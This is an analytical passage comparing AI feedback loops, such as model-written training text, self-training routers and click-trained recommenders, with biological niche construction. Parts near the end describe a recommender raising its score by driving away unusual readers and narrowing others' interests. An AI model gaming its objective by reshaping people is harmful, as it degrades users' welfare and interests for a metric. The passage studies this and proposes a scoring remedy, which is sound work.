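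In *The homogenizing effect of large language models on human expression and thought*, Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2026) review evidence that when people use chatbots to polish their writing, it becomes more uniform, and their politics, age or personality become harder to infer from it. They argue that later models learn from this more uniform text. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) describes a similar loop for opinions, in which developers train models on people's preferences while the models influence those preferences.

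People who know an AI system is learning from them can also change its training data on purpose. Lauren Treiman and colleagues at Washington University in St. Louis had people play a bargaining game in which they could reject an unfair offer by giving up money themselves. Those who thought their choices would train an AI system rejected unfair offers more often, because they wanted to teach it fairness. They continued to do so even when no AI was involved.

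### Self-training and inherited code

Some AI systems produce their own training data. Gao and colleagues treat this as a form of performative prediction. One of their examples is a router, a program that decides which language model should answer a question. The router's choices determine which answers the developers collect, and it then learns from those answers. If it rarely sends questions to one model, it will have little evidence that the model has improved.

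Models also leave behind code. Anthropic, for example, says its model Claude writes much of the company's code. If so, later versions of Claude will probably do much of their work in code that earlier versions wrote.

Public text also resembles an ecological inheritance. If the total amount of text grew by 10 per cent a year and AI models wrote half of all new text, their share of the total would rise from zero to about 19 per cent after five years and 31 per cent after ten. If they then stopped writing and the total kept growing at the same rate, their share would take more than seven years to halve. Long-lasting resources such as worked soil create similar delays in Laland's mathematical models.

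### How far the comparison with niche construction holds

Krueger and colleagues don't mention niche construction, but later writers do. In *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, Dalla Riva (2026) points out that model-written text enters later training data and model-written code becomes infrastructure. Models therefore help make the reality they are supposed to represent, which he discusses as niche construction. In *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence*, Baciak, Cellucci and Falkowski (2026) apply the term to recent developments in AI agents. They leave most of the testing of their theory to future research, and two of the three work for a company, Ekta.

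*The dynamics of cultural systems* (2026) compares digital platforms to niche construction. Once a platform has many users, apps and compatible devices, they make it harder for people to leave. *Dynamics of niche construction in adaptable populations evolving in diverse environments* (2023), a simulation of evolving populations, suggests that niche construction can be seen as a kind of meta-learning, in which one learning process adjusts another, as in population-based training.

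Whether the comparison is exact depends on how engineers train the system. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) describes gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting a model to reduce its errors, as the most obvious selection pressure on today's systems. But gradient descent gradually changes a single system instead of favouring some heritable variants over others, so it is more like the learning an animal does during its lifetime.

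Population-based training involves selection in the biological sense because the learners differ, copies inherit those differences, and better performers leave more copies. In the number-guessing test, a learner also changes the conditions in which the training method compares it with others. This comes close to meeting the strict criteria proposed by Laland, Matthews and Feldman, who require a significant change to the environment, an effect on selection and an evolutionary response. A single recommender that retrains on clicks on its own recommendations changes its environment but has no population to evolve.

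Deployed systems may undergo selection even if no engineer uses population-based training. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) treats each running copy of a model as an individual and counts the copies carried into the next cycle as its offspring. Copies can earn revenue or attention that pays for more copies, so a recommender that keeps people clicking has high fitness by this measure. A company that tries several versions on live users and keeps the most profitable one does by hand much of what population-based training automates.

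Krueger and colleagues explain the effect of rotation in terms of "relative fitness", because rotation gives the benefits of one learner's sacrifice to a rival. Suppose half the learners in the guessing test guess too high. With rotation, every learner has the same chance of inheriting an easy first number, but only those who guess too high incur the extra 0.25 in error. They always do worse than the others, even though the population as a whole does better because of them. In biology, selection for niche construction that requires a sacrifice should weaken in the same way when unrelated neighbours share the benefits.

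This suggests that the incentive to change people will be strongest for platforms that keep the same users for years, because they can benefit from having made those users more predictable. A company that releases text onto the public web has less to gain from deliberately altering that text, because it shares any benefit with its competitors. It also suffers only part of the harm if it makes the text worse, like a yam farmer whose clearing breeds mosquitoes that bite the whole village. Platforms are therefore more likely to face the problem Krueger and colleagues describe, and the public web is more likely to suffer from neglect.

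The comparison is least reliable when used for reassurance. Laland and Brown expect people's surroundings to suit them partly because people build to meet their own needs. Bodily needs limit what they can usefully build. Someone heating a house has to reach a temperature the human body can tolerate, because they can't change the body to suit a freezing room. An earthworm likewise has to keep its soil moist.

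A recommender trained to predict clicks is scored on how well its predictions match people's choices, so its score can improve if either changes. Driving away unusual readers and narrowing the interests of the rest can raise the score, just as predicting their choices more accurately can. The result is a better fit by the only standard used in training, but that standard does not include readers' welfare. Food companies can also profit from products that harm their customers, but they work largely with tastes that evolution has already shaped, whereas a recommender can help create the tastes it then satisfies.

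People choose how the system is scored, however, and can change it. A news service could keep the recommender from influencing a randomly chosen group of readers and score it on how well it predicts their clicks. Making other readers more predictable would not improve that score. The service would still need a separate measure of whether readers were better off, because accurate predictions of clicks don't show that the articles are good for them.
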